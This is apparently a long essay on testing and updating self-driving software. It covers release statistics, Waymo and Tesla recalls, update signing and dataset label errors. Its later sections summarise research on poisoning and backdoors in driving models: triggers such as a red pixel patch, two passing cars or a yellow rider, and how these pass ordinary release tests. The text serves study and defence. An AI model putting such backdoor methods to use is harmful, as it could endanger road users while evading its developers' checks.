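A simple rule is to accept a new model only if it beats the old one in closed-loop simulation on the same scenarios. This rule would have rejected the version of AutoVLA whose open-loop score and collision rate both more than doubled.

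A new version can be hard to judge because it may fail less often overall but more often in a particular situation. If the old version fails in 200 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails in 150, the new one may have fixed 90 old failures and introduced 40 new ones, all involving stopped school buses. Engineers need to examine every scenario that the old version passed and the new one failed. They can also set minimum scores for particular situations, so that smoother lane changes can't make up for driving past a stopped school bus. They also have to score progress along the route as well as collisions.

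A worse version can also pass by luck. If a team tries 20 candidates no better than the current version, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by accident, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To guard against this, the team can retest the chosen candidate on scenarios that weren't used to select it.

Small differences are hard to measure, so a developer might accept a new version with a collision rate up to 1 per cent higher in exchange for another benefit. Twenty such releases could raise the collision rate by 22 per cent, even though each passed the test. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the latest one, would reveal the decline.

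### How many miles does one version need?

The most direct evidence that a version is safe comes from driving it on real roads, but fatal crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous distance. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

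e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ *n*, or about 3/*n*

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a developer needs about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that a version's death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week covers 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 69 weeks on a single version. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, the test would take more than two and a half years.

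Developers replace their software much sooner. Waymo began replacing the software covered by its school bus recall about seven weeks after deploying it broadly. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 14 million miles in that time. Even if nobody had died, the formula could not rule out a fatality rate about 20 times that of human drivers.

If each car changed itself, a mile driven by one would no longer count as evidence about another. At 1,000 miles a week, each car would need 275,000 weeks, or about 5,300 years, to drive 275 million miles by itself, and it couldn't change again during that time. After one week without a fatal crash, we could conclude only that the car probably has fewer than one every 333 miles.

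The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that each fatal crash kills one person. It also assumes that the cars use the same kinds of roads as the human drivers in the comparison. The national rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a comparison with sober drivers in modern cars would require even more miles.

Driving 275 million miles without a death is also a hard test to pass. A version exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass 5 per cent of the time. A version ten times safer would pass about 74 per cent of the time. A version that had caused one death would need about 435 million miles to pass.

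Since nobody waits that long, developers also rely on other evidence, such as minor crashes, which are common enough to measure quickly. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of minor crash every 500,000 miles. A new version would have to drive 1.5 million miles without one to show, with the same confidence, that it does at least as well. A fleet of 4,000 cars can drive that far in under three days, but a single car that had changed itself would need 29 years. Fewer minor crashes don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Waymo also reported no collisions from its school bus fault, so even a perfect count of crashes would not have revealed the fault.

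Simulation helps by skipping the uneventful miles. If cars encounter a particular hazard once in a million miles, 1,000 simulated encounters represent a billion miles of exposure to it. If none ends in a collision, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of 3 collisions per 1,000 encounters, or 0.3 per 100 million miles. This bound covers only that hazard, and it holds only if the simulated hazard is realistic and the encounters vary as much as real ones do.

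Earlier versions' records can also help show that a new version is safe, if the versions are similar. Suppose earlier versions have driven 275 million miles without a death, which puts the upper bound on their death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. If engineers can show that the new version is at most 20 per cent more dangerous, its upper bound is 1.2 × 1.09, or about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, before it has driven anywhere. Waymo's published safety record is useful partly because it spans many versions. But engineers have to justify the 20 per cent from tests, and the school bus fault shows how changing one part of the software can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

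A supporter of online learning could make the same argument, since self-modifying cars would all start from one tested model. The argument would hold if someone could guarantee that each car's driving stayed close to that model's.

### Faults that arrive with an update

A staged release limits how many cars have a new fault before anyone notices it, but it catches frequent faults much more reliably than rare ones. If the first stage is 200 cars out of 4,000 and they drive 200,000 miles in a week, a fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 miles has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once that week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only an 18 per cent chance, but after full release it will occur about four times a week across the fleet. During the staged release, engineers can also compare the old and new versions in the same cities and weather.

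In October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3, a test version of its driver-assistance system, to selected customers. Within about a day, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew it, restored the previous version and soon released a corrected one, 10.3.1. In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 11,704 vehicles, Tesla blamed a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. Tests in a data centre could easily miss this kind of fault unless they run on the car's own hardware.

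Waymo's school bus fault took longer to find. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained that its software includes features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the fault until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

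The new predictions and the old features may have worked well enough when tested separately. The car made its mistake when it set off again after stopping for the bus, so engineers had to test the predictions and features together in a simulation that continued past the stop.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo identified this event through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. They may have had to separate the effect of the new software from the effect of the new school year, which puts more school buses on the road.

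On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, while the rollout was still under way. Releasing a fix gradually leaves the fault in some cars for longer, but fewer cars are affected at first if the fix has a fault of its own. Waymo didn't explain in the filing why it released a new fix instead of going back to the software from before 20 August.

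It also didn't say whether it had retrained a network, rewritten a rule or done both. It said only that the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, and includes other improvements around school buses.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was on every affected car, but the total number is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times.

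Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it didn't end the problem. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the cars drove much further after the fix than before it. For example, if they drove 26 million miles with the faulty software and 150 million between the fix and the query, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had cut the rate by 80 per cent. Without the total and the mileage, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual change.

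The later incidents may also have other causes. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the aggregator HeadTopics and so a weak source, describes a January 2026 incident in which a car stopped behind a school bus and requested remote help. A remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove on. Better driving software might not have prevented this. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA intends to identify the causes. Opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found the fix inadequate.

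### New software or fewer roads

A company can also reduce risk without changing how its cars drive, by keeping them away from situations they handle badly. Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes for flooded roads as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Restrictions like these can't cause a regression in the driving model because they don't change it. But the cars still have the original fault. A weather restriction, for example, won't keep them off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

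Waymo first dealt with closed freeway lanes by restricting where its cars drove, and added new software later. After the April 2026 incidents in Phoenix, it restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the May incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo submitted a recall report for 3,871 vehicles to NHTSA on 2 July, listing the software and operational changes separately. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The operational changes help Waymo identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them, and allow more remote assistance if a car enters one anyway. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25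 June and finished the installation on 29 June. It didn't say whether the first cars to return to freeways already had the new software.

Waymo also didn't say whether the improved recognition came from retraining. That is plausible, since self-driving cars usually recognise objects with a neural network, but a new rule could also make a car slow down near cones. Because Waymo introduced the software and the operational changes at around the same time, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

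Closed-lane incidents resumed in October. Waymo responded by taking its cars off freeways, and filed another recall on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that one car briefly used the shoulder to try to get around a police rolling roadblock, and that three others entered an active construction zone. The reports don't establish whether the June software failed to cover these situations or a later version made the cars worse at them.

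Rivers and AutoSpies both report that the November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, but this figure still needs to be confirmed from the filing. The Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms the recall without giving a number.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that don't stay stopped when they lose sight of a police officer directing traffic. This time the software fix was already in place. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began releasing it in mid-September, about four months after the collision that prompted the recall. The rollout took roughly seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school bus fix.

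The date of a recall does not reliably show when the cars had the fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), submitted in May 2025, Waymo recalled software on 1,212 vehicles, covering versions older than its release of 7 November 2024. Assessing a particular version's performance therefore requires knowing when the cars were running it.

### Keeping forged versions out

An attacker who could install software on the cars wouldn't need to get past any of these tests. To prevent this, manufacturers sign their updates. The manufacturer runs the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight in the driving model would produce a different string. The manufacturer then uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature from the string.

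Each car stores a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. When an update arrives, the car calculates the file's hash and checks the signature against it. If someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the car doesn't install it. A car can repeat the check every time it starts, in case someone has changed the software since it was installed.

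An attacker can get past a signature check by sending an old version of the software, because the manufacturer really did sign it. That version may have a security hole that a later release closed. Rollback protection prevents this by giving each release a higher number than the last. The car stores in protected memory the highest number it has accepted, and rejects any release with a lower one. The manufacturer's signature has to cover the number, or an attacker could change it.

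Because the car rejects older software, withdrawing a bad release is slightly more complicated: the car would also reject the previous version when the manufacturer tried to restore it. The manufacturer can still restore it by signing the older software again under a new, higher version number. An attacker can't do the same without the private key, so manufacturers have to guard it closely. They can also require signatures from several keys kept in different places, so that stealing one isn't enough.

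A valid signature shows that the manufacturer issued the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software drives well. Waymo's cars would have accepted the August 2025 release as genuine, and if someone had tampered with the training data, the manufacturer would have signed the resulting model like any other.

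## Unintended errors in fleet data

Training data contains errors even if nobody has tampered with it. If one in a thousand of the six billion labels in Tesla's 2021 clips was wrong, the network trained on six million wrong labels. No developer can find all of them, and every car receives whatever the network learns from those that remain. Training therefore has to produce nearly the same driving whether or not a few records are wrong.

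Learning from fleet data that contains errors is easiest when the errors are random, because they largely cancel out over many records. Collecting more data doesn't remove errors that tend in one direction. If labels place other cars 1 metre too far ahead on average, adding a million labels with the same bias will leave the average error at 1 metre.

### Missing pedestrians and misplaced cars

To measure label errors, researchers label the same pictures again, more carefully. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this for four public datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, including KITTI and Cityscapes, two widely used collections of street scenes. Over three rounds, annotators marked every object they could see, adding any that earlier rounds had missed. Others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then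 searched 600 random KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for visible objects without a label.

The original KITTI labels missed 41.5 per cent of visible objects and the Cityscapes labels missed 11.1 per cent. Even the new labels missed 11.6 and 3.8 per cent. The 41.5 per cent figure overstates KITTI's errors because its annotators deliberately left some regions unlabelled and marked them "don't care". A stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators largely agreed on. In that count, missing boxes equalled 2.4 per cent of KITTI's original labels, badly placed boxes 5.5 per cent and wrong classes 1.2 per cent. For Cityscapes, the figures were 3.6, 2.1 and 0.1 per cent.

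*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier audit of KITTI's pedestrians alone, which found at least 18 per cent of labels missing or inaccurate. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) describes a program that picked out only 0.4 per cent of the labels in part of Waymo's public dataset for human review. Those labels were suspicious but not confirmed to be wrong, so the lower figure doesn't show that Waymo's labels are better than KITTI's.

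A missing label does more harm than a missing picture, because the training program treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises the network for detecting someone there. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels but 27.3 against new labels. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones. RT-DETR had apparently learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left unlabelled.

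Labels can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. Annotators fit a box to the laser points on the car, but the dataset gives every box in the scan the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) calculated a physically possible path for each vehicle that matched the laser points at the times the lidar recorded them, then compared the original boxes with these paths.

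In ten sequences from each of three datasets, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed. This sample doesn't give an error rate for the full datasets, especially since the researchers chose the Argoverse 2 sequences for their fast traffic. Argoverse 2 boxes tended to be ahead of the real vehicle and MAN TruckScenes boxes behind it, so more data from either dataset would not remove its bias.

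A miscalibrated sensor can cause a similar problem. If a camera points 1 degree away from the direction in the car's records, an object 50 metres ahead appears about 0.9 metres (50 × tan 1°) to one side, roughly a quarter of a lane. These errors partly cancel out across the fleet if the angle varies randomly from car to car, but not if a factory mistake tilts every camera the same way.

### What a model learns at a stop sign

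Even with perfect labels, the driving in a recording may be bad. Suppose a fleet records 100 passes at a stop sign, in which 95 drivers stop and 5 go through at 20 mph. A model has to predict one speed, *v*, at the stop line. If it trains on squared error, the training program minimises:

95*v*² + 5(20 − *v*)²

The minimum is at the mean speed, 5 × 20 ÷ 100 = 1 mph. The car creeps over the line, which none of the 100 drivers did. If the model trains on absolute error instead, the total for speeds between 0 and 20 mph is:

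95*v* + 5(20 − *v*) = 100 + 90*v*

The absolute error is smallest at *v* = 0, the median speed, so the car stops. Squared error gives a record more influence on the result the further it is from the prediction, while absolute error gives every record equal influence, so 5 reckless drivers can't outweigh 95 careful ones.

Now suppose 60 of the 100 drivers roll through at 4 mph and the other 40 stop. The mean speed is 2.4 mph and the median is 4 mph, so training on absolute error makes the car worse than training on squared error. The median is a robust statistic, meaning that a few extreme records can't move it far. Robust statistics protect a model from errors in a minority of records, but they can't correct an error that most of the records share.

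Real traffic may be closer to this second case. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Elluswamy said only 0.5 per cent of people actually stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. This is a company claim, not an independent measurement, but if it is roughly right, a model that copies the typical driver won't learn to stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the software to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. During the same drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the line.

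Tesla had earlier built rolling stops into its software on purpose. In its *Important Safety Recall* letter, Tesla told owners that the function let cars enter all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function first reached a limited group of test users in October 2020. Tesla decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. Nothing in the recall suggests that the software learned this from drivers, so an outsider who sees a car roll through a stop sign can't tell whether it learned to do so from people or was designed to.

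Speeding raises the same problem. In *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, Tesla says its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 samples in which the car was over the limit, and reports that in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. But where most drivers speed, the median speed is also over the limit. Keeping up with traffic may be safer than driving much more slowly, but the developer should establish that separately, because the recordings show only that drivers commonly do it.

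### One bad record in a million, or five in forty

Mathematicians call a training method stable if replacing one record hardly changes the resulting model. More precisely, if two training sets of *n* records differ in only one record, the errors of the two resulting models on any scene differ by at most a small number β. Under certain conditions, β shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

For example, suppose the training program minimises the average error plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)|*w*|². Suppose also that the error forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights, and that its slope never exceeds *L*. Each record contributes 1/*n* of the average, so replacing one changes the slope by at most 2*L*/*n*. The penalty makes the bowl curve upwards at a rate of at least λ, so the lowest point can't move far:

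change in weights ≤ 2*L* ÷ (λ*n*)

With ten times as many records, this limit is ten times smaller. This guarantee doesn't directly apply to driving models, because the error of a neural network has many local minima instead of one. But the stop-sign example shows the same effect. One driver who goes through at 20 mph raises the mean speed by 0.2 mph among 100 passes, and by only 0.002 mph among 10,000.

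This gives little reassurance about rare scenes, because the effect of bad records depends on how many records are relevant to the scene. Suppose a fleet has a million clips, of which 40 show a police officer signalling traffic to stop, and in 5 of these the recorded driver ignores the officer. The bad records are 0.0005 per cent of all the data but 12.5 per cent of the data on this situation. If those 5 drivers passed at 20 mph and the other 35 stopped, the mean speed across the 40 clips is 2.5 mph, and millions of miles of highway driving do almost nothing to correct it.

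With enough kinds of rare scene, some will have many bad records by chance. If 5 per cent of records are wrong at random, a set of 40 has about a 4.8 per cent chance of containing at least 5 wrong ones. Among 1,000 kinds of rare scene with 40 records each, about 48 would have at least that many. Real errors may be more concentrated. In the audits, annotators most often missed objects that were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and such objects also tend to make a scene difficult to drive through.

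Such failures barely change the average score because most clips show easy driving. An error of 1 on each of the 40 police clips raises the average over a million clips by only 0.00004. Engineers can make the police clips count for more by showing each one to the network 100 times, but the 5 bad records then also appear 100 times and still make up 12.5 per cent of the police data.

Near-duplicates can have this effect by accident. A 10-second clip has 360 frames at the 36 frames per second that Kothari reports for Tesla's cameras. If a labelling program mistakes a shadow for a kerb, it may repeat the mistake in most of those frames. Robotaxis also drive past the same corners every day, and a network learns much less from 100 clips of one corner than from clips of 100 different corners. Engineers have to keep all the clips of a corner in either the training data or the test data, or the network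 can pass the test by memorising the corner.

### Learning from the previous model

Software writes many of the training labels, and in a driverless fleet it also does most of the driving. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, by Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, shows what can go wrong when one model is trained on another's output. They trained a driving model on unlabelled YouTube videos. Five teacher networks estimated how the car carrying the camera had moved, and the average of their estimates was used as the label. The estimates were particularly unreliable in bad weather and on abrupt turns, where accurate labels would help the driving model most.

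The researchers used disagreement among the five teachers as a sign that a label might be wrong. Like Waymo's Critic, this check can miss a mistake that the models share.

Errors can also build up from one version to the next. Let *b* be the speed at which a version creeps over stop lines. Each retraining adds a new error *e*, and independent checks remove a share *a* of the old one:

*b*(new) = (1 − *a*) × *b*(old) + *e*

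If each retraining adds 0.5 mph to the speed at which a car crosses the stop line and nobody checks, a model that originally stopped properly will cross at 5 mph after ten releases. If checks remove half of the old error each time, the speed levels off at *e* ÷ *a* = 1 mph, where *e* is the error added by each retraining (0.5 mph) and *a* is the fraction of the old error removed (0.5). Real errors won't grow this regularly, but the formula shows why each new version needs some information that did not come from its predecessor, such as lidar measurements, traffic law or complaints from riders.

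### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can learn the wrong rule even if every label is right and every driver is competent. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example, in which the recordings show the dashboard as well as the road. The brake indicator is on while the driver is braking, and a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. The network can therefore predict braking from the indicator and ignore the hazard that made the driver brake. When a model relies on something that accompanies an action instead of what causes it, researchers call this causal confusion.

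Such a model can score very well on recordings. Suppose a driver brakes once in a minute of driving, recorded at 10 frames per second. A model that repeats what the driver did in the previous frame will be wrong in only 2 of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. On the road, it would never start braking, because the indicator stays off until the car brakes.

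Removing the dashboard from the image isn't enough, because the car's recent speed also reveals whether it has been braking. More recordings of the same kind don't help either, since they contain the same pattern. One answer is to hide the car's past motion some of the time. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that the developers of ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model, did this at random during training. But a car needs some record of its own motion, or it can't tell whether it has already stopped at a stop sign.

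Closed-loop training is another answer, because a model that waits for its own brake light before braking hits something and receives a penalty. Neither method has solved the problem, which *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls an open challenge, including for models that can describe a scene in words. In the CausalDriveBench test, driving models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of their predicted paths. A model may correctly explain that it should brake for a pedestrian while its driving depends on something else.

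### Cleaning the data without losing the rare events

Software can catch some errors by comparing sensor data and labels. If the lidar detects something solid where the labels show empty road, or a labelled car jumps 2 metres between frames, the sensor data or the labels contain an error. These checks take a lot of computing. Justo Miro and colleagues corrected only ten sequences per dataset because their method would have taken too long on full datasets.

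Automatic checks also raise many false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues flagged every object in Cityscapes that a detector found but the annotators had not labelled. This caught 99.6 per cent of the label errors, but only 1.5 per cent of the flags were real errors. When they flagged only the detections with the highest confidence, 28 per cent of the flags were real errors, but the flags caught only 44 per cent of all the label errors. Ranking detections by confidence did better than three specialised methods, which earlier studies had tested mainly on artificial errors.

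People can judge the flagged cases, but this takes a lot of time. In the 2025 pedestrian audit, asking 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian took about 38 seconds of work in total, and the most thorough check took 125 seconds. At 38 seconds each, checking six billion labels would take 63 million hours, or a year's work for more than 30,000 people. Reviewers also tend to accept what they are shown, which matters when software drafts the labels and people correct them. For Cityscapes, support for a class was about 6 percentage points higher when annotators saw it as a suggestion, although no such bias appeared for KITTI.

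Reviewers can also judge the driving itself. *Cars that learn from humans*, a forum post and so a weak source, quotes a Tesla engineer saying the company trained only on clips of people handling the situation well. Human graders looked for driving worthy of "a five-star Uber driver". Such grading can remove a bad habit even if most drivers share it, provided the graders recognise it as bad. But few people drive well in the hardest situations, so the model may get hardly any examples of them.

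An easier option is to give suspicious records less weight. In the first stop-sign example, if each of the 5 drivers who went through counts as a fifth of a normal record, the mean speed falls from 1 mph to 20 ÷ 96, or about 0.2 mph.

The same method can also remove the data the fleet was searching for. Suppose that on another street, 95 drivers pass at 30 mph and 5 brake hard because a child has run into the road. A filter that uses only speed finds 5 unusual records out of 100, just as it did at the stop sign. If it discards them, the model loses its only examples of braking for a child. The filter also needs to account for what was in the road, and it will still discard these records if the annotators missed the child.

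Lai and colleagues try to repair uncertain records by replacing doubtful points on the car's path with an average of neighbouring points, and they filter out only the noisiest examples. Averaging removes jitter from the estimates, but it could also flatten a real swerve that lasted half a second.

When most drivers make the same mistake, developers can add a rule. Take the 60 drivers who roll through at 4 mph and the 40 who stop. For speeds up to 4 mph, the total absolute error is 240 − 20*v*, so the model prefers to roll. If each of the 100 records also carries a penalty of *c* for every mph at the stop line, the total becomes:

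240 + (100*c* − 20)*v*

When *c* is above 0.2, the model does best by stopping, even though most people didn't stop. The rule works only if the software has identified the stop sign, so a missing label can make it fail. Developers also have to write exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through.

Held-out tests of rare scenes can show whether any of this has worked, but they use up scarce data. If engineers set aside 20 of the 40 police clips for testing, only 20 remain for training. Even if the model passes on all 20 test clips, the upper limit on its failure rate from the 3/*n* formula is about 15 per cent.

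The test labels have to be right too. If 12.5 per cent of them are wrong, a model that handles every scene correctly will score 87.5 per cent, while one that has learned the same errors could score 100. When Justo Miro and colleagues added position errors of a realistic size to the labels of a public test, a detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its original 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting labels left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged, so a developer may still be able to tell which of two versions is better using flawed labels. But the developer needs accurate labels to decide whether either version is good enough to release, and having several experts check 20 test clips takes far less work than cleaning a million training clips.

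## Deliberate manipulation of fleet data

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what a model learns. Accidental errors are untargeted, but an attacker can put all the bad records into one kind of scene that the release tests don't cover, and make each record look ordinary.

Poisoning alters the weights *w* of a model *f*(*x*; *w*), so it affects every car that receives the new version. An attacker can also fool a finished model by altering its input *x*. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and the software read it as 80. The mirror alters the input for one car in one place, and without it the same software would read the sign as before because its weights never changed. A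 doctored sign could alter both *x* and *w* only in a car that learns as it drives.

A recording of the mirror trick could even help the developer, since with the right label it makes a useful training example.

### Who could alter the training data

Anyone can stage a scene in front of a passing fleet car without access to the company. They control what the sensors pick up, but not whether the clip is worth uploading, what label it gets or what driving the model learns from it. A staged scene is more likely to be selected than ordinary traffic because developers search for unusual clips, but it is probably harmless if annotators label it correctly.

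Owners have more influence, because their driving can become an example that the network learns to copy. Without modifying the car, an owner could drive badly only when a particular cue is present. An owner who broke into the car's computer could also send recordings of drives that never happened. This risk matters more for Tesla and Comma.ai, which collect data from customers' cars, than for Waymo, whose customers don't own the robotaxis.

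A labelling contractor may handle clips from thousands of cars. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI with labelling. A third, BDD100K, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. A contractor who draws boxes around objects could leave out a pedestrian but normally couldn't change how the recorded car steered. A contractor who rated possible manoeuvres, as Xiaomi's annotation process requires, would influence the driving more directly.

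People who publish data can influence the models of developers they have never dealt with. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the public collection's 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The price is low because the collection consists of links, and someone who takes over a linked web address can change the image. Driving datasets usually come as fixed files, which are harder to change, but Lai and colleagues trained their driving model on YouTube videos, which anyone can upload.

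Someone who publishes a pretrained model can hide a behaviour directly in its weights. A developer who builds on that model could inspect every clip in their own dataset and find nothing wrong.

Insiders are the hardest attackers to stop because an employee might have access to the recordings, labels, selection rules and training code, and might also be able to remove the test that would reveal the tampering.

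### Degrading the driving or hiding a backdoor

Let *D* be the clean training set and Δ the records that the attacker adds. Gupta and Passerone define the poisoned set as:

*D*′ = *D* ∪ Δ, where |Δ| ≤ *k*

The limit *k* is the largest number of records the attacker can insert. The developer trains on *D*′ without knowing about Δ and gets the weights *w*′ instead of *w*. The attacker chooses the records in Δ to make *w*′ as harmful as possible while keeping *D*′ similar enough to *D* to pass the developer's data checks. An attacker may also delete or alter existing records. Altering a record counts as two changes because it removes the original and adds a new one.

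An attacker who wants to degrade the model generally tries to raise its average error over all driving. This requires a lot of access, because the bad records have to outweigh good ones in many kinds of scene. The attack is also easy to notice, because a car that drives badly everywhere fails its release tests. The developer may lose weeks of work, but the bad version is unlikely to reach the road.

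A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. The attacker wants two things from the poisoned model:

without the trigger: *f*(*x*; *w*′) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*)

with the trigger: *f*(*x* + trigger; *w*′) = the attacker's chosen action

Ordinary release tests cover only the model's behavior without the trigger, since testers have no reason to put the trigger in a test scene. A backdoored model can therefore pass thousands of scenarios and score as well as a clean one.

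Good clips also don't dilute a backdoor the way they dilute accidental errors. In the earlier example of a police officer stopping traffic, there were 35 good clips to offset five bad ones. If an attacker invents a cue that no clean clip contains, there are no good clips showing that cue to offset the attacker's.

### A red square, two passing cars and a vanishing cyclist

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor on a network that learned to play a simple car racing game by copying an expert program. The game shows the road in a 96-by-96-pixel image, and the player can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The researchers put a 3-by-3-pixel red square in the corner of 5 per cent of the frames in which the expert accelerated, which was 2.31 per cent of all the data. They left the recorded actions unchanged.

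When the red square appeared, the poisoned network accelerated 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a network trained on clean data. Without the square, the poisoned network averaged 839 points and the clean one 841, so the score did not reveal the backdoor. A less conspicuous patch of grey noise worked 80 per cent of the time.

Checking the labels would not have revealed this attack because they were all correct. The network learned to associate the square with accelerating, much as a network can learn to associate a lit brake indicator with braking.

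The trigger's effect depended heavily on its timing. When the researchers showed the red square at 100 random moments in a drive, the average score fell from 833 to 795. When they showed it only at moments when the network had high confidence in another action, such as turning, the average fell to about −4,700. Accelerating on a straight does little harm, but accelerating into a bend takes the car off the track, where the network has hardly any training.

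This experiment was much simpler than an attack on a real car, because the researchers edited the square into the image digitally, always in the same place. An attacker on a road would need a physical object that the network recognises at different distances, angles and times of day.

Chen and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using the movements of other cars as the trigger. In one version, the backdoor makes the self-driving car turn sharply left when two cars pass it at the same time, one on each side. They tested this in the MetaDrive driving simulator, on models trained by reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded drives. The models received their surroundings as a list of measurements, so they didn't have to find the cars in camera images.

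The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the data. The trigger was two cars passing together. In the easiest driving task, the poisoned model always reached its destination without the trigger and never reached it with the trigger. In the hardest task, it failed 33 per cent of the time without the trigger and every time with it. The clean model failed 18 per cent of the time, so in this task the backdoor may have damaged normal driving enough for a developer to notice. A more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, caused failure in only 56 per cent of the hardest drives.

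At first the backdoor was also far too sensitive, and a single passing car could set it off. The researchers fixed this by matching the poisoned recordings with an equal number of recordings in which the self-driving car behaved properly during similar manoeuvres. The attacker therefore had to supply roughly twice as much data as the 10 per cent figure covers.

A backdoor can stay hidden in a large fleet only if its trigger hardly ever occurs by chance, and ordinary traffic may produce even a precise trigger like this one. If two cars passed in the right way once every million miles, cars in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would suddenly swerve left about four times a week, and the developer would soon investigate.

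*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a driving system in which a world model predicts the next four frames of video from the previous four. A separate action model plans the car's path using the world model's internal representation of the future. The researchers added a delivery rider in yellow, coming towards the car, to the first four frames of some nuScenes clips and left the next four unchanged, with no rider. From these clips, the world model learned to predict that a rider in yellow is about to disappear.

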